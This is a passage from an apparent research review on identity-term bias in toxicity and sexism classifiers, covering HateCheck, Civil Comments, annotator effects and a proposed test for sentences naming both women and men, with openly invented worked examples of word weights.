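With differences this large, pinned AUC would be unreliable. The new AUCs were lower and varied more between groups than those on the template sentences, so the template test had understated the problem. But largely the same groups were most affected in both tests. Perspective inflated its scores most for harmless comments about black, gay and Jewish people, and least for those about men, Christians and Asians.

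The bias measures on Civil Comments depend on the labels being right, a weakness the templates don't have. If raters overreact to comments about gay people, a classifier that copies them will look unbiased. The team tried to limit this problem by collecting many ratings per comment.

### HateCheck

In HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues returned to short artificial sentences but covered many more kinds of speech. It has 29 functions, each testing one ability, such as recognising hate phrased as a question. Eighteen contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones. The harmless sentences are hateful ones with minimal changes, so "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". The team removed the few sentences on which annotators disagreed too much, along with all others built from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

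The team tested four classifiers in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT that it had trained on different collections of tweets. The others were Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. These are the shares of harmless sentences that they flagged, with the missed hate in the last row:

| Sentences | Number | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
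|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, "I live with two [group]" | 126 | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Positive, "[group] are great" | 189 | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate, "No [group] deserves to die" | 133 | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Replies that quote hate | 173 | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| All hateful sentences (missed) | 2,563 | 25% | 35% | 11% | 91% |

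SiftNinja made no errors on either identity-term test, but only because it flagged almost nothing. A classifier's false positive rate is hard to interpret without its false negative rate.

The first three classifiers handled swearing well, so they could distinguish some harmful uses of a word from harmless ones. They had not learned to do this for names of groups, or for hateful phrases that the rest of the sentence rejects. Perspective flagged positive statements roughly three times as often as neutral ones. This may be because "[group] are great" makes a general claim about a group, as hateful sentences often do, while "I live with two [group]" does not.

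Perspective's results also show a weakness in the earlier measures. Its accuracy on sentences that differed only in the group they named was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. Comparing groups would have suggested hardly any problem, although Perspective flagged almost half of the positive statements. Equality differences can also miss this error. If a classifier flags every harmless sentence that names any group, and the test contains only such sentences, the equality difference is 0. To detect the error, a test also needs sentences that name no social group.

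The BERT model trained on the smaller collection got only 35% of the sentences about women right, against about 70% for the other groups. Most of the errors about women must be hateful sentences that the model missed. Each group has 421 sentences, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. The model got 274 wrong for women, so even if it flagged all 96 harmless ones, the other 178 errors were hateful sentences it missed.

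Reclaimed slurs also distort comparisons between groups on the full HateCheck, because they appear only for some groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) corrects for this with within-template excess error. For each template that exists for all seven groups, it subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for a given group, then averages the differences over the templates. One language model flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 harmless sentences about black people that it flagged contained reclaimed slurs, and its excess error for black people was only 3.6 percentage points.

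### Artificial sentences or real comments?

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) argue in *GPT-HateCheck* that HateCheck's sentences are simpler than online language and do not reflect how abuse differs between groups. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write more varied sentences, and used another model to check that each sentence matched its intended function. Testing a strong hate speech classifier on the 4,731 sentences that passed revealed weaknesses that HateCheck had missed.

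More realistic sentences also reintroduced doubtful labels. One sentence labeled as abuse against an unprotected group calls for eradicating all heterosexuals, although HateCheck's definition protects people on the basis of sexual orientation.

Labels on real posts can be worse. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes a competition to detect sexism. Two of the organisers examined 100 texts that all ten leading systems had classified differently from the labels, and decided that 24 of the labels were mistaken. In 17 of these cases, the annotators had apparently overlooked sexism that the systems flagged. The sample also contained 24 genuine false positives, so 17 of the 41 apparent false positives, or about 40%, were correct flags. These were the hardest texts in the test and the share is surely lower elsewhere, but researchers who study over-flagging look at exactly this kind of text.

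Using both kinds of test on the same classifiers shows how much the choice matters. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, did this with BERT models, using HateCheck and real posts that contain identity terms:

| Classifier | FPR on real posts | FPR on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, original training data | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, with minimally edited examples | 0.43 | 0.08 |
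| Sexism, original training data | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The hate speech model did better on HateCheck than on the real posts, and the sexism model did worse. The two tests also gave conflicting results on whether the edited training examples helped. Disputed labels on the real posts may explain some of this, but the edits offer a simpler explanation. More than half of them changed words for feelings, and HateCheck makes many of its harmless sentences the same way, so the model had in effect been trained on examples like those in the test.

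The objection to templates therefore seems right when we want to measure how often a classifier wrongly flags real users' comments, since that requires real comments. It is weaker when we want to know whether a particular word causes a flag, because a template lets us change that word alone, and hardly anyone disputes that the sentence is harmless. Röttger and colleagues stress that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

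### A test for "women and men"

None of these template tests checks how a classifier classifies a sentence that names two groups. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* compares male and female terms, but in separate sentences. HateCheck includes women but not men. Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 1.00 for both "female" and "male" from the start, so testing these terms one at a time would not have revealed a problem with sentences that contain both.

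A suitable test would put the pair, each term alone and some neutral nouns into the same frame, and add a comparison that really is derogatory. The scores below are invented, and z is the sum that the classifier turns into a score:

| Sentence | Score | z |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers attended the meeting | 0.05 | −3 |
| Parents attended the meeting | 0.05 | −3 |
| Teachers and parents attended the meeting | 0.05 | −3 |
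| Women attended the meeting | 0.12 | −2 |
| Men attended the meeting | 0.12 | −2 |
| Women and men attended the meeting | 0.73 | +1 |
| Men are better leaders than women | 0.95 | +3 |

The neutral nouns show that neither the frame nor the word "and" causes the high score. "Women" and "men" each raise z by 1 compared with a neutral noun. If their effects added up, the pair would have a z of −1 and a score of 0.27. The actual z is 2 higher, and this difference is the effect of combining the two terms. Without the single-term sentences, we could not distinguish this effect from ordinary identity-term bias occurring twice in one sentence.

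The derogatory sentence catches a classifier that would otherwise pass by flagging nothing. The test should also include harmless comparisons, such as the sentence about height that Samory and colleagues give as a rewrite of a sexist one. They define sexism to include flattering but belittling ideas, such as the idea that women are pure and need protection, so a test of a sexism detector should include comparisons that express such ideas too.

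The test would need dozens of sentence frames, because rewording changed Seshadri and colleagues' results so much. No single frame should supply most of the sentences, and the test should include both "women and men" and "men and women". Pairs such as "Muslims and Christians" would show whether the reaction is specific to gender. Several annotators should check every sentence, as they did for HateCheck.

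Researchers could build a companion test from Civil Comments. Its raters could select more than one gender, so researchers can find harmless comments that mention both women and men and calculate a BPSN AUC for them. Surana's similar analysis of the collection found 0.88 for comments about women and 0.87 for comments about men, against an overall AUC of 0.94. But Surana counted each comment only under the first group mentioned, so the results don't separate comments that mention both from comments that mention one.

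## Why sexism and stereotype detectors flag sentences that name women and men together

People often express sexism by comparing women with men, as in "Men are better leaders than women", so a sexism detector has to pick up comparisons. "Women and men attended the meeting" contains the same two nouns but doesn't compare them. If a detector learns that sentences with both nouns tend to be sexist, it treats the pairing as a sign of comparison and flags the harmless sentence too.

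A simpler explanation is that each noun may raise the score a little on its own, so a sentence with both may cross the threshold. Most of the published evidence fits either explanation and comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

### Comparisons in the definition of sexism

Samory and colleagues based their codebook, the guide for their annotators, on seven questionnaires that psychologists published between 1972 and 2015 to measure sexism and related attitudes. People who fill in such a questionnaire agree or disagree with a list of statements. From these and other questionnaires, the oldest from 1936, the team collected 764 statements, of which 536 were sexist and 228 expressed the opposite view. The codebook sorts sexist content into four categories, shown here with examples that are mostly paraphrased:

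| Category | What it covers | Statement from a questionnaire | Tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Expectations | how women and men are supposed to behave | A woman should not seem smarter than the man she is dating | Girls should not be football commentators |
| Stereotypes & Comparisons | supposed differences between men and women | "Men are better leaders than women" | Women cannot drive |
| Endorsements of Inequality | reasons why inequality is fine | Men should get preference over women for many jobs | Equality is getting out of hand, because we are different |
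| Denying Inequality & Rejection of Feminism | claims that inequality is over, or hostility to feminism | Many women want hiring policies that favour them over men | Feminism is a poison of victimhood |

"Stereotypes & Comparisons" was the largest category of sexist content in all three of the team's Twitter collections that contained much sexism. In this category, according to the codebook, people express supposed differences between women and men "through explicit comparisons and stereotypes".

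All four questionnaire statements mention both sexes, but none of the four tweets does. Eight examples are too few to settle much, but the contrast makes sense, because someone who tweets that women can't drive leaves the reader to fill in "compared with men". The team did not report how many tweets in the largest category contain an explicit comparison. So the size of the category shows that sexist tweets often generalise about women, but it is weaker evidence that they often name men as well.

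Other projects also treat claims about differences as a form of sexism. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* has a class for claims that men and women differ by nature, which make up 12% of its 4,854 sexist comments. Its example, "Men and women's brains are wired different bro", joins the two nouns with "and", as the sentence about the meeting does. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) told language models to look for stereotypes, which it explained as "how genders are traditionally seen and compared to each other".

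But people who oppose sexism have to compare the sexes too. One of the old questionnaire statements says the "modern girl" is entitled to the same freedom as the "modern boy". Anyone who reports a pay gap or counts the women and men on a board also names both sexes. So a comparison is a good sign of sexism only in a collection of texts where harmless comparisons are rare.

### What a detector learns from such data

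Collections of sexist tweets can easily end up like that because sexism is rare in a random sample, so researchers search for it. One of the collections that Samory and colleagues relabelled came from a search for phrases typical of flattering but belittling sexism, and another came from keywords that tended to bring up sexist or racist tweets. The harmless tweets were mostly about other subjects.

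Suppose a collection has 500 sexist and 500 harmless tweets. "Women" appears in 200 of the sexist tweets and 50 of the harmless ones, while "women" and "men" appear together in 60 sexist tweets and 5 harmless ones. A tweet with "women" then has an 80% chance of being sexist, and a tweet with both words has a 92% chance. A network that can represent word combinations would make fewer errors if it treated the pair as a stronger sign of sexism than "women" alone. These counts are invented. Samory and colleagues don't report the real ones, but anyone could count them in the data they released.

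They do show how far a detector can get on gender words alone. Their crude rule, which calls a tweet sexist if it contains any gendered word, reached a macro F1 of 73% on the older tweets with their original labels. The F1 score for a class combines the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there and the share of the class's texts that the rule finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for the sexist and harmless classes. If half the tweets are sexist, a rule that sorts 73% of each class correctly gets this score.

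The rule would flag "Women and men attended the meeting". As Samory and colleagues point out, it works because of how people collected and labelled the tweets. Training rewards a detector for learning a similar rule.

Their logistic regression, which adds up word weights, did much better than the rule, with an F1 of around 90% on the older tweets. To make the test harder, the team then asked crowdworkers to turn sexist tweets into harmless ones with as few changes as possible. The instructions gave the example "women are usually not as smart as men", which a worker could change to "as smart as men" or "not as tall as men". When these edited tweets replaced all the harmless tweets in the test, the F1 fell below 70%.

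Replacing "smart" with "tall" changes the sum z only by the difference between the two words' weights. Unless the classifier learned a large weight for "smart" in training, the harmless sentence scores about the same as the sexist one.

But Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) checked the edits against word lists in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* and found that 79% changed a gender word. In their example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". Gender words that stayed in the text therefore can't explain the whole drop, so the detector must also have relied on other words that the workers left alone.

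### Why edited examples raised the weight of "women"

The published word weights show what those other words were. They also show how the weights changed when the team put edited tweets into the training data, in place of half of the ordinary harmless ones:

| Strongest signs of sexism, original training | Weight | Strongest signs of sexism, with edited tweets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexist | +3.83 | sexist | +4.57 |
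| girl | +2.94 | girl | +3.28 |
| rt | +2.89 | women | +3.19 |
| man | +2.05 | man | +2.80 |
| not | +1.80 | girls | +1.63 |

"Rt" marks a retweet and has nothing to do with sexism. "Women" was not in the original top five, so its weight was at most 1.80. With the edited tweets, its weight rose to 3.19.

This result follows from how workers made the edited tweets, even though those tweets were all harmless. In the pair about sports commentators, the words "should", "not", "commentate" and "sport" are in both the sexist and the harmless version, so only "females" can help the detector tell the two apart. Over many such pairs, training moves weight from the shared words to the gender words. "Rt" and "not" did drop out of the top five. The three strongest signs of a harmless tweet became "people", "kid" and "person", probably because workers often replaced "women" or "girl" with these words.

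This is an improvement in one respect. The original detector treated "Kat", the name of a television host, as a sign that a tweet was harmless, because many of the tweets attacking her were rude but not sexist. Sen and colleagues describe gender words as "core" features of sexism, unlike incidental features such as this name, and found that training on edits made detectors rely more on core features.

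But a gender word is a core feature only in the sense that a sexist sentence usually has to mention women or men. Most sentences that mention them are not sexist, and a single weight can't represent both facts. Edits of the "tall" type could teach a detector the difference, because they keep both nouns and change the claim, but they were a minority. When Sen and colleagues later tested detectors on harmless posts with gender words, the ones trained on edits produced more false positives.

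### A worked example

An invented detector shows how the weights combine. Like the logistic regression above, it adds up word weights, counting each word in a sentence only once. "Women" has a weight of 1.2, "men" 1.0, "worse" 0.9 and "than" 0.6. All other words have a weight of 0, and the constant is −1.8. The detector flags sentences that score above 0.5.

| Sentence | z | Score | Flagged | Sexist |
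|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men attended | −0.8 | 0.31 | no | no |
| Women attended | −0.6 | 0.35 | no | no |
| Women and men attended | +0.4 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| More women than men attended | +1.0 | 0.73 | yes | no |
| Women are paid worse than men | +1.9 | 0.87 | yes | no |
| Women drive worse than men | +1.9 | 0.87 | yes | yes |

Neither noun is enough for a flag, but the two together are.

Raising the site's threshold to 0.7 would clear "Women and men attended" and still catch the insult about driving, but "More women than men attended" would remain flagged. No threshold can separate the sentence about pay from the one about driving, because they have the same score. The detector also gives that score to "Men drive worse than women" and "Women do not drive worse than men". In Samory and colleagues' original model, "not" had a weight of +1.80, so denying a sexist claim by adding "not" would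 tend to raise the score.

To separate the sentence about attendance from the one about driving without relying on the threshold, the model needs a way to represent the comparison. Suppose we lower the weight of "women" to 0.3 and that of "men" to 0.2, remove the weights of "worse" and "than", and add a term that is 1 only if "women", "men" and "worse" are all present. If this term has a weight of 3.2, "Women and men attended" has a z of −1.3 and a score of 0.21, while the sentence about driving still scores 0.87.

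The sentence about pay also still scores 0.87 because it contains the same three words. To classify it correctly, the model has to represent what the sentence compares, since driving badly would be a fault in women, while low pay is how employers treat them. The model also has to represent whether the writer makes the claim, denies it or quotes someone else.

A network such as BERT can represent much of this. Samory and colleagues note that it can connect the two halves of a comparison even when they are far apart in a long sentence. BERT was also the best of their detectors on average. But as with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, it will probably learn to do this only if the training data contain enough harmless sentences about women and men.

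The questionnaire statements are a hard test of this ability because the sexist and egalitarian ones cover the same subjects in the same dry tone. The best detector trained on all the team's sources, a BERT model whose training data included edited tweets, reached an F1 of 63% on them. A logistic regression trained on the older tweets and their original labels reached 42%. Unfamiliar phrasing explains some of the low scores, since survey questions don't read like tweets. But even a detector trained on other questionnaire statements reached only 72%. It had just a few hundred statements to learn from, so the result doesn't show that such models can't do the task. But it does suggest that the 90% on tweets came largely from clues that disappear when sexist and non-sexist sentences are both about gender.

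### Which harmless texts detectors flag

Error analyses of other detectors confirm that gender words cause false positives. They say less about pairs.

Sultana, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Identification of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Discriminatory Texts*, trained a BERT model on 11,007 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. The model wrongly flagged 190 of 9,583 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Two of the researchers sorted these errors by cause and attributed 51.13% of them (about 97 comments) to general words for women, such as "girl", "lady", "woman" and "female". Another third came from discussions of games with sexual content.

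The category is looser than a figure with two decimal places implies. The only example given is "One of my random blonde moments; will fix", and "blonde" is not on the team's list of general words for women. The comment also arguably repeats a stereotype and deserved its flag. The team has no matching list of general words for men, only a few family roles such as "dad" and "husband". These errors are ordinary identity-term bias, and the analysis doesn't show whether comments that also mentioned men were wrongly flagged more often.

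A detector of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, shows a similar effect. According to *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), the detector, a logistic regression, classified every neutral control sentence correctly but flagged 16.5% of the harmless sentences about gender and 31.9% of the sentences that condemn misogyny.

The false positives in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* are more relevant to sentences that name women and men together. Two of the organisers read the errors that all ten leading systems had made. They found replies to sexism, criticism of an individual woman's behaviour, and neutral descriptions of groups associated with sexism. The example of a neutral description explains the ideas of Men Going Their Own Way, an online movement of men who avoid relationships with women. Both this comment and the quoted reply to sexism mention women and men. We would expect this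 if the systems used comparison as a cue, but we would also expect it in any conversation about sexism, and the organisers did not look into it.

The low share of false positives is more striking. Of the 162 comments that all ten systems misclassified, 38% were harmless comments flagged by mistake. In an earlier competition on hate speech against women and immigrants, false positives made up 89% of the top three systems' errors. The organisers attribute the change to the subtle sexism in their collection, which is easier to miss. The harmless comments in the collection may also have helped. Half of the collection came from searches that combined words like "she" or "girl" with Perspective scores, and 76% of all the comments were not sexist. The training data must therefore have included thousands of harmless comments about women.

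Arabic data show a similar pattern. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), native speakers labelled 6,731 YouTube comments from Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco. The comments came from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and inheritance, so the sexist and harmless ones belonged to the same discussions. The researchers trained two BERT-type models on this data. They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, giving it instructions and at most a few examples.

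One researcher then sorted the errors and found that both versions of the GPT test had flagged 26 comments that were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law, while both trained models had flagged only 9. In one comment that only GPT got wrong, the writer asks when a wife who is always working and studying will have time for her husband. All three annotators considered the comment harmless.

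The trained models wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments than GPT, perhaps because their training data included plenty of harmless debate about husbands and wives. But they had also learned these particular annotators' standards, so we can't credit the harmless examples alone. They also missed more of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, 12% to 26% depending on the test set, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT.

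### Word attributions and the missing test of pairs

Another way to look for a comparison cue is to find the words that most influence a detector's decisions. Jeyaraj and Delany (2024), in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, did this with BERT models trained on three collections of texts about men and women. Each text either fits a gender stereotype or contradicts one. They picked the three most influential words in each text using two measures, attention and SHAP. Attention is the weight that the network gives a word as it processes the text, and SHAP is an estimate of how much the word changed the prediction.

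In all three collections, gendered words made up a larger share of the influential words when the model predicted a stereotype than when it predicted the opposite. But adjectives and verbs mattered most relative to their frequency. For "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", the most influential words were "she", "liked" and "bake". The model also called "She is outside doing yard work" a stereotype, apparently because it had not learned which activities are stereotypically associated with each gender.

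If verbs and adjectives matter so much, a dull verb like "attended" might keep the score of a harmless sentence low. We can't tell from these models, because they were trained without neutral texts and could only label a text as a stereotype or its opposite. The ranking method is also doubtful, because Jeyaraj and Delany divided the attention score by the SHAP value. Of two words with equal attention, the one with the smaller positive effect on the prediction therefore ranks higher.

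In *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) took 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. They checked whether hate speech classifiers gave both sentences in each pair the same label. One classifier flagged "Gay men care more about fashion than anything else" but not the version about straight men, so changing the group changed the label. But replacing one group with another doesn't change how many groups a sentence names, so a classifier that overreacts to any sentence with both "women" and "men" could easily pass this test.

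No published study appears to have put "women", "men" and "women and men" into the same harmless sentence and compared the scores. The claim that detectors treat the pair as a sign of stereotyping is therefore an inference from how people define sexism, how they collect examples, and the errors detectors make on gender words.

The missing test would also show which explanation is right, which affects how to repair a detector. In the worked example, the pair raises z by exactly the sum of what the two nouns add separately, so that detector flags the sentence without having learned anything about comparisons. Training it on harmless sentences about women and harmless sentences about men should lower the two weights. A detector that has learned to react to the pair would probably also need harmless sentences that mention both.

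## How annotators' stereotypes pass into classifiers

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse either because people abuse that group more often or because annotators see abuse that isn't there. Suppose a collection has 100 comments about each of two groups, and 20 of each 100 are abusive. If annotators also mark 12 harmless comments about the first group as abusive, 32% of that group's comments will be labelled abusive, compared with 20% of the other's. A classifier trained on these labels will tend to score comments about the first group higher, even though comments about both groups were equally likely to be abusive. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) concludes that changes to the model alone cannot directly remove this kind of bias.

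### Men's and women's ratings

An early test, *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), used about 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by about ten crowdworkers on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Men agreed with each other slightly more than women did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.494 for men and 0.468 for women.

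Women's scores were also 0.043 lower on average, and the team concluded that women found the comments less toxic. That seems to be a misreading, because lower scores in this dataset mean more toxicity. *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* (Excell and Al Moubayed, 2021) points out that the scale runs from −2 for "very toxic" to +2 for "very healthy". *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings of the same Wikipedia comments and found that women called 16.4% of them toxic and men 12.1%. The gap between native and non-native speakers of English was larger, at 16.9% against 11.8%.

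Binns and colleagues then trained 30 logistic regressions, ten on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture. These are the shares of toxic comments that the first two kinds caught:

| Trained on ratings by | Caught, if men's ratings decide what is toxic | Caught, if women's ratings decide |
|---|---|---|
| men | 46% | 42% |
| women | 47% | 43% |

Classifiers trained on men's ratings performed almost the same as those trained on women's, and both did worse when tested against women's ratings. The paper describes this as more false positives for women, but the classifiers recognised harmless comments about equally well when tested against either group's ratings, so the extra errors must be abusive comments they missed.

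Part of the gap may be noise. The team averaged ten randomly drawn ratings per comment, but only about a third of the ratings came from women, so ten draws from women's ratings often repeated the same three or so opinions, which made the averages harder to predict. When Excell and Al Moubayed trained BERT models on men's and women's ratings separately, the models trained on women's ratings performed 1.8% better.

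These differences are mostly in overall strictness, which raises the scores of all comments, whether they mention gay people or football. Annotators produce identity-term bias only if they are stricter about some groups than about others, and none of these comparisons measured that.

### Raters from the groups concerned

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of Americans rate 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and another third mentioned LGBTQ people. Each pool gave every comment five ratings.

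Overall, control raters labeled slightly less content as abusive than raters in the other two pools did, whereas we would expect them to label more if outsiders' prejudice were the main source of false positives. Their odds of calling a comment an attack on someone's identity were 10% lower than LGBTQ raters' and 6% lower than African American raters'. Their odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than LGBTQ raters' and did not clearly differ from African American raters'.

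The pools disagreed strongly on one comment in eight, and the control pool was harsher in those cases. Of the comments it disputed with the African American pool, the control pool rated 7.2% toxic, while the African American pool rated 4.5% toxic. About 71% of the disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using raters from the groups concerned. But with five ratings per pool, any two pools will sometimes differ a lot by chance, especially on ambiguous comments, and comments about identity may be more ambiguous.

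Group membership only roughly predicts what someone believes. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) used standard psychological questionnaires to measure annotators' beliefs directly, and had the annotators relabel two collections of posts. Those with stronger right-wing authoritarian attitudes called more posts sexist, while those who favoured hierarchy between groups, or resented efforts to help women, called fewer posts sexist. So conservative attitudes don't all affect labels in the same way, and a sexism detector could inherit either tendency from its annotators. The study also found that annotators' attitudes biased language models' sexism judgments.

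### Warmth and competence

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), by Davani, Atari and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to trace stereotypes from annotators into a classifier. Their revised version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), adds two classifiers.

Their starting point is a theory from social psychology, the stereotype content model. It holds that people judge a group on two dimensions. Warmth is about intentions, such as whether the group seems friendly and trustworthy, and competence is about the ability to act on them. The 2021 version gives examples of how Americans tend to see different groups:

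| | Seen as competent | Seen as less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Seen as warm | Christians, heterosexual people | elderly people, disabled people |
| Seen as cold | Asian people, rich people | homeless people, Arabs |

In the first of the three studies, 857 American adults rated eight groups from 1 to 8 on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The first three ratings made up the warmth score, and the fourth was the competence score. Participants then labelled 56 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Seven posts mentioned each group, and the team had picked posts on which trained annotators disagreed.

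Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave that group. Warmth had no clear effect. Average competence ratings ranged from 5.8 for communists to 7.7 for Jewish people, a difference that would correspond to about 6% more hate labels. Participants also seemed to disagree less about groups they considered competent, although the formula Davani and colleagues print for disagreement counts agreement, presumably by mistake.

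People were more likely to see hate against groups they respected. If a classifier learned this habit, it would flag too many harmless posts about those groups. The 2021 version also reports the opposite pattern, using a reaction-time test of unconscious bias. Participants with a stronger bias against a group gave more hate labels to posts about it.

The second study looked at 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained annotators had labelled. Nobody had asked these annotators about their beliefs, so the team estimated stereotypes from word vectors trained on Wikipedia. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 words related to competence. The team calculated warmth scores the same way, using 184 words related to warmth. "Man" had the highest competence score and "elder" the highest warmth score.

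Here the result for competence was reversed, and posts about groups with higher competence scores were *less* likely to have a majority of hate labels. Davani and colleagues suggest that the trained annotators may have been more alert to hate against marginalised groups, or that Gab users actually wrote more hate about those groups. Annotators also disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores on either dimension.

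A more basic problem with comparing the two studies is that people's ratings and the word-vector scores are almost unrelated across the eight groups that both studies cover (correlations of −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth). Eight groups is a small sample, but this result gives little reason to think that the vectors measure the beliefs that affected the labels in the first study.

### Which groups the classifiers got wrong

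In the third study, the team trained BERT 100 times on a random 80% of the Gab posts and tested it on the rest. The classifier performed poorly, with an average F1 score of 48%. For each group term, the team calculated a false positive ratio by dividing the number of false positives by the number of all posts that mention the term. The usual false positive rate, which divides by the number of harmless posts only, would be at least as high. The ratio averaged 0.58 across the terms. It was 1.00 for "bisexual" and several other terms, but only 0.03 for "Buddhist". The ratio for missed hate averaged 0.12, with a maximum of 0.49 for "homosexual".

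Some of the extreme values probably rest on very few posts. A post should land in the test set about 20 times in 100 runs, so the 13 total appearances of "non-binary" suggest a single post. Half of the terms had fewer than about 40 posts.

The team then tested whether the word-vector scores predicted the errors. This table shows how much the errors changed for each additional point of warmth or competence, with the figures for the last two classifiers calculated from rounded coefficients:

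| Classifier | False positives, warmth | False positives, competence | Missed hate, warmth | Missed hate, competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −8.4% | −20.3% | −3.6% | −9.8% |
| RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT | −4% | −14% | +2% (not significant) | +5% |
| Support vector machine | −5% | −9% | −1% (not significant) | −9% |

(One passage of the 2021 version calls the figures of 3.6% and 9.8% false positives, but they belong to missed hate.)

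All three classifiers wrongly flagged more posts about groups with low scores. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned from large amounts of other text and could have picked up stereotypes there. The support vector machine, which adds up word weights, learns only from the Gab posts. Since it shows the pattern too, the posts or their labels must cause at least some of it.

The effect is small, however. On the 1-to-8 scale that the 2023 version uses to compare the scores, the groups rated least and most competent are only about 0.9 points apart. Unless the team rescaled the scores in some other way, BERT's false positives would differ by about 18% between these two groups, while the actual ratios range from 0.03 to 1.00. The analysis also overstates the statistical significance because it counts repeated tests of the same post as separate evidence. Stereotypes measured this way explain only a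 little of why "bisexual" and "Buddhist" had such different results.

### When a group's name outweighs a compliment

A classifier can also be biased in how it uses the rest of the sentence. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined this in a public RoBERTa model trained on Civil Comments. The model's developers had already tried to reduce its identity-term bias. It gives separate scores for toxicity and several subtypes, including insults and attacks on identity.

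The classifier normally responds to sentiment as we would hope. It gave "I saw these people" a toxicity score of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised the score to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

To test how naming a group affects the model's scores, the team wrote sentences like "Women are …" and completed them with adjectives from very negative to very positive. The model turns each text into a list of numbers before scoring it. The team averaged these lists over 50 sentences of one kind, such as those with "women" and a neutral adjective, and then moved the lists for 1,000 random tweets slightly towards that average. The sensitivity of a label is the share of tweets whose score for that label then rises. A value of 0.24 means that the score rose, by any amount, for 24% of the tweets.

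| "… are [adjective]" | Toxicity, neutral adjective | Identity attack, neutral adjective | Toxicity, very positive adjective | Identity attack, very positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Immigrants | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Muslims | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Gay people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
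| Black people | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Disabled people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neutral statement about women almost always raised the identity attack score but usually did not change the toxicity score. Testing only the toxicity score could therefore miss most of the problem. Praise removed the effect for women, so the adjective did influence the model's output.

For gay and Black people, even words like "wonderful" did not cancel the effect of the group's name. But the adjective still affected the insult score for gay people, whose sensitivity fell from 0.91 with neutral adjectives to 0 with positive ones. Because the measure can't go above 1, it can't show whether "terrible" raises the identity attack score more than "wonderful" does.

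The model may also make the opposite error and miss insults against disabled people. Very negative adjectives raised the toxicity score for only 41% of the tweets about them, compared with 93% of those about "these people".

All of these sentences make a general claim about a group, as stereotypes do. A sentence such as "Women attended the meeting" might have much less effect.

### Biased labels or unequal abuse?

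Most of these classifier results could occur without any prejudice among annotators, because some groups receive more abuse than others. In Civil Comments, comments about gay or lesbian people are about twice as likely to be toxic as comments about women, and the model was more sensitive to "gay people". Unequal abuse could also explain the Gab results. If Gab users mostly attack groups with low warmth and competence scores, a classifier trained on perfectly labelled posts would still learn to associate those groups' names with abuse.

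Dixon and colleagues' repair worked, but that does not rule out biased labels. Adding harmless passages would lower the score of "gay" whether too large a share of the passages containing the word had been labelled toxic because of real abuse or because annotators had overreacted. Google's report that it rechecked Perspective's labels and found them correct is better evidence against overreaction.

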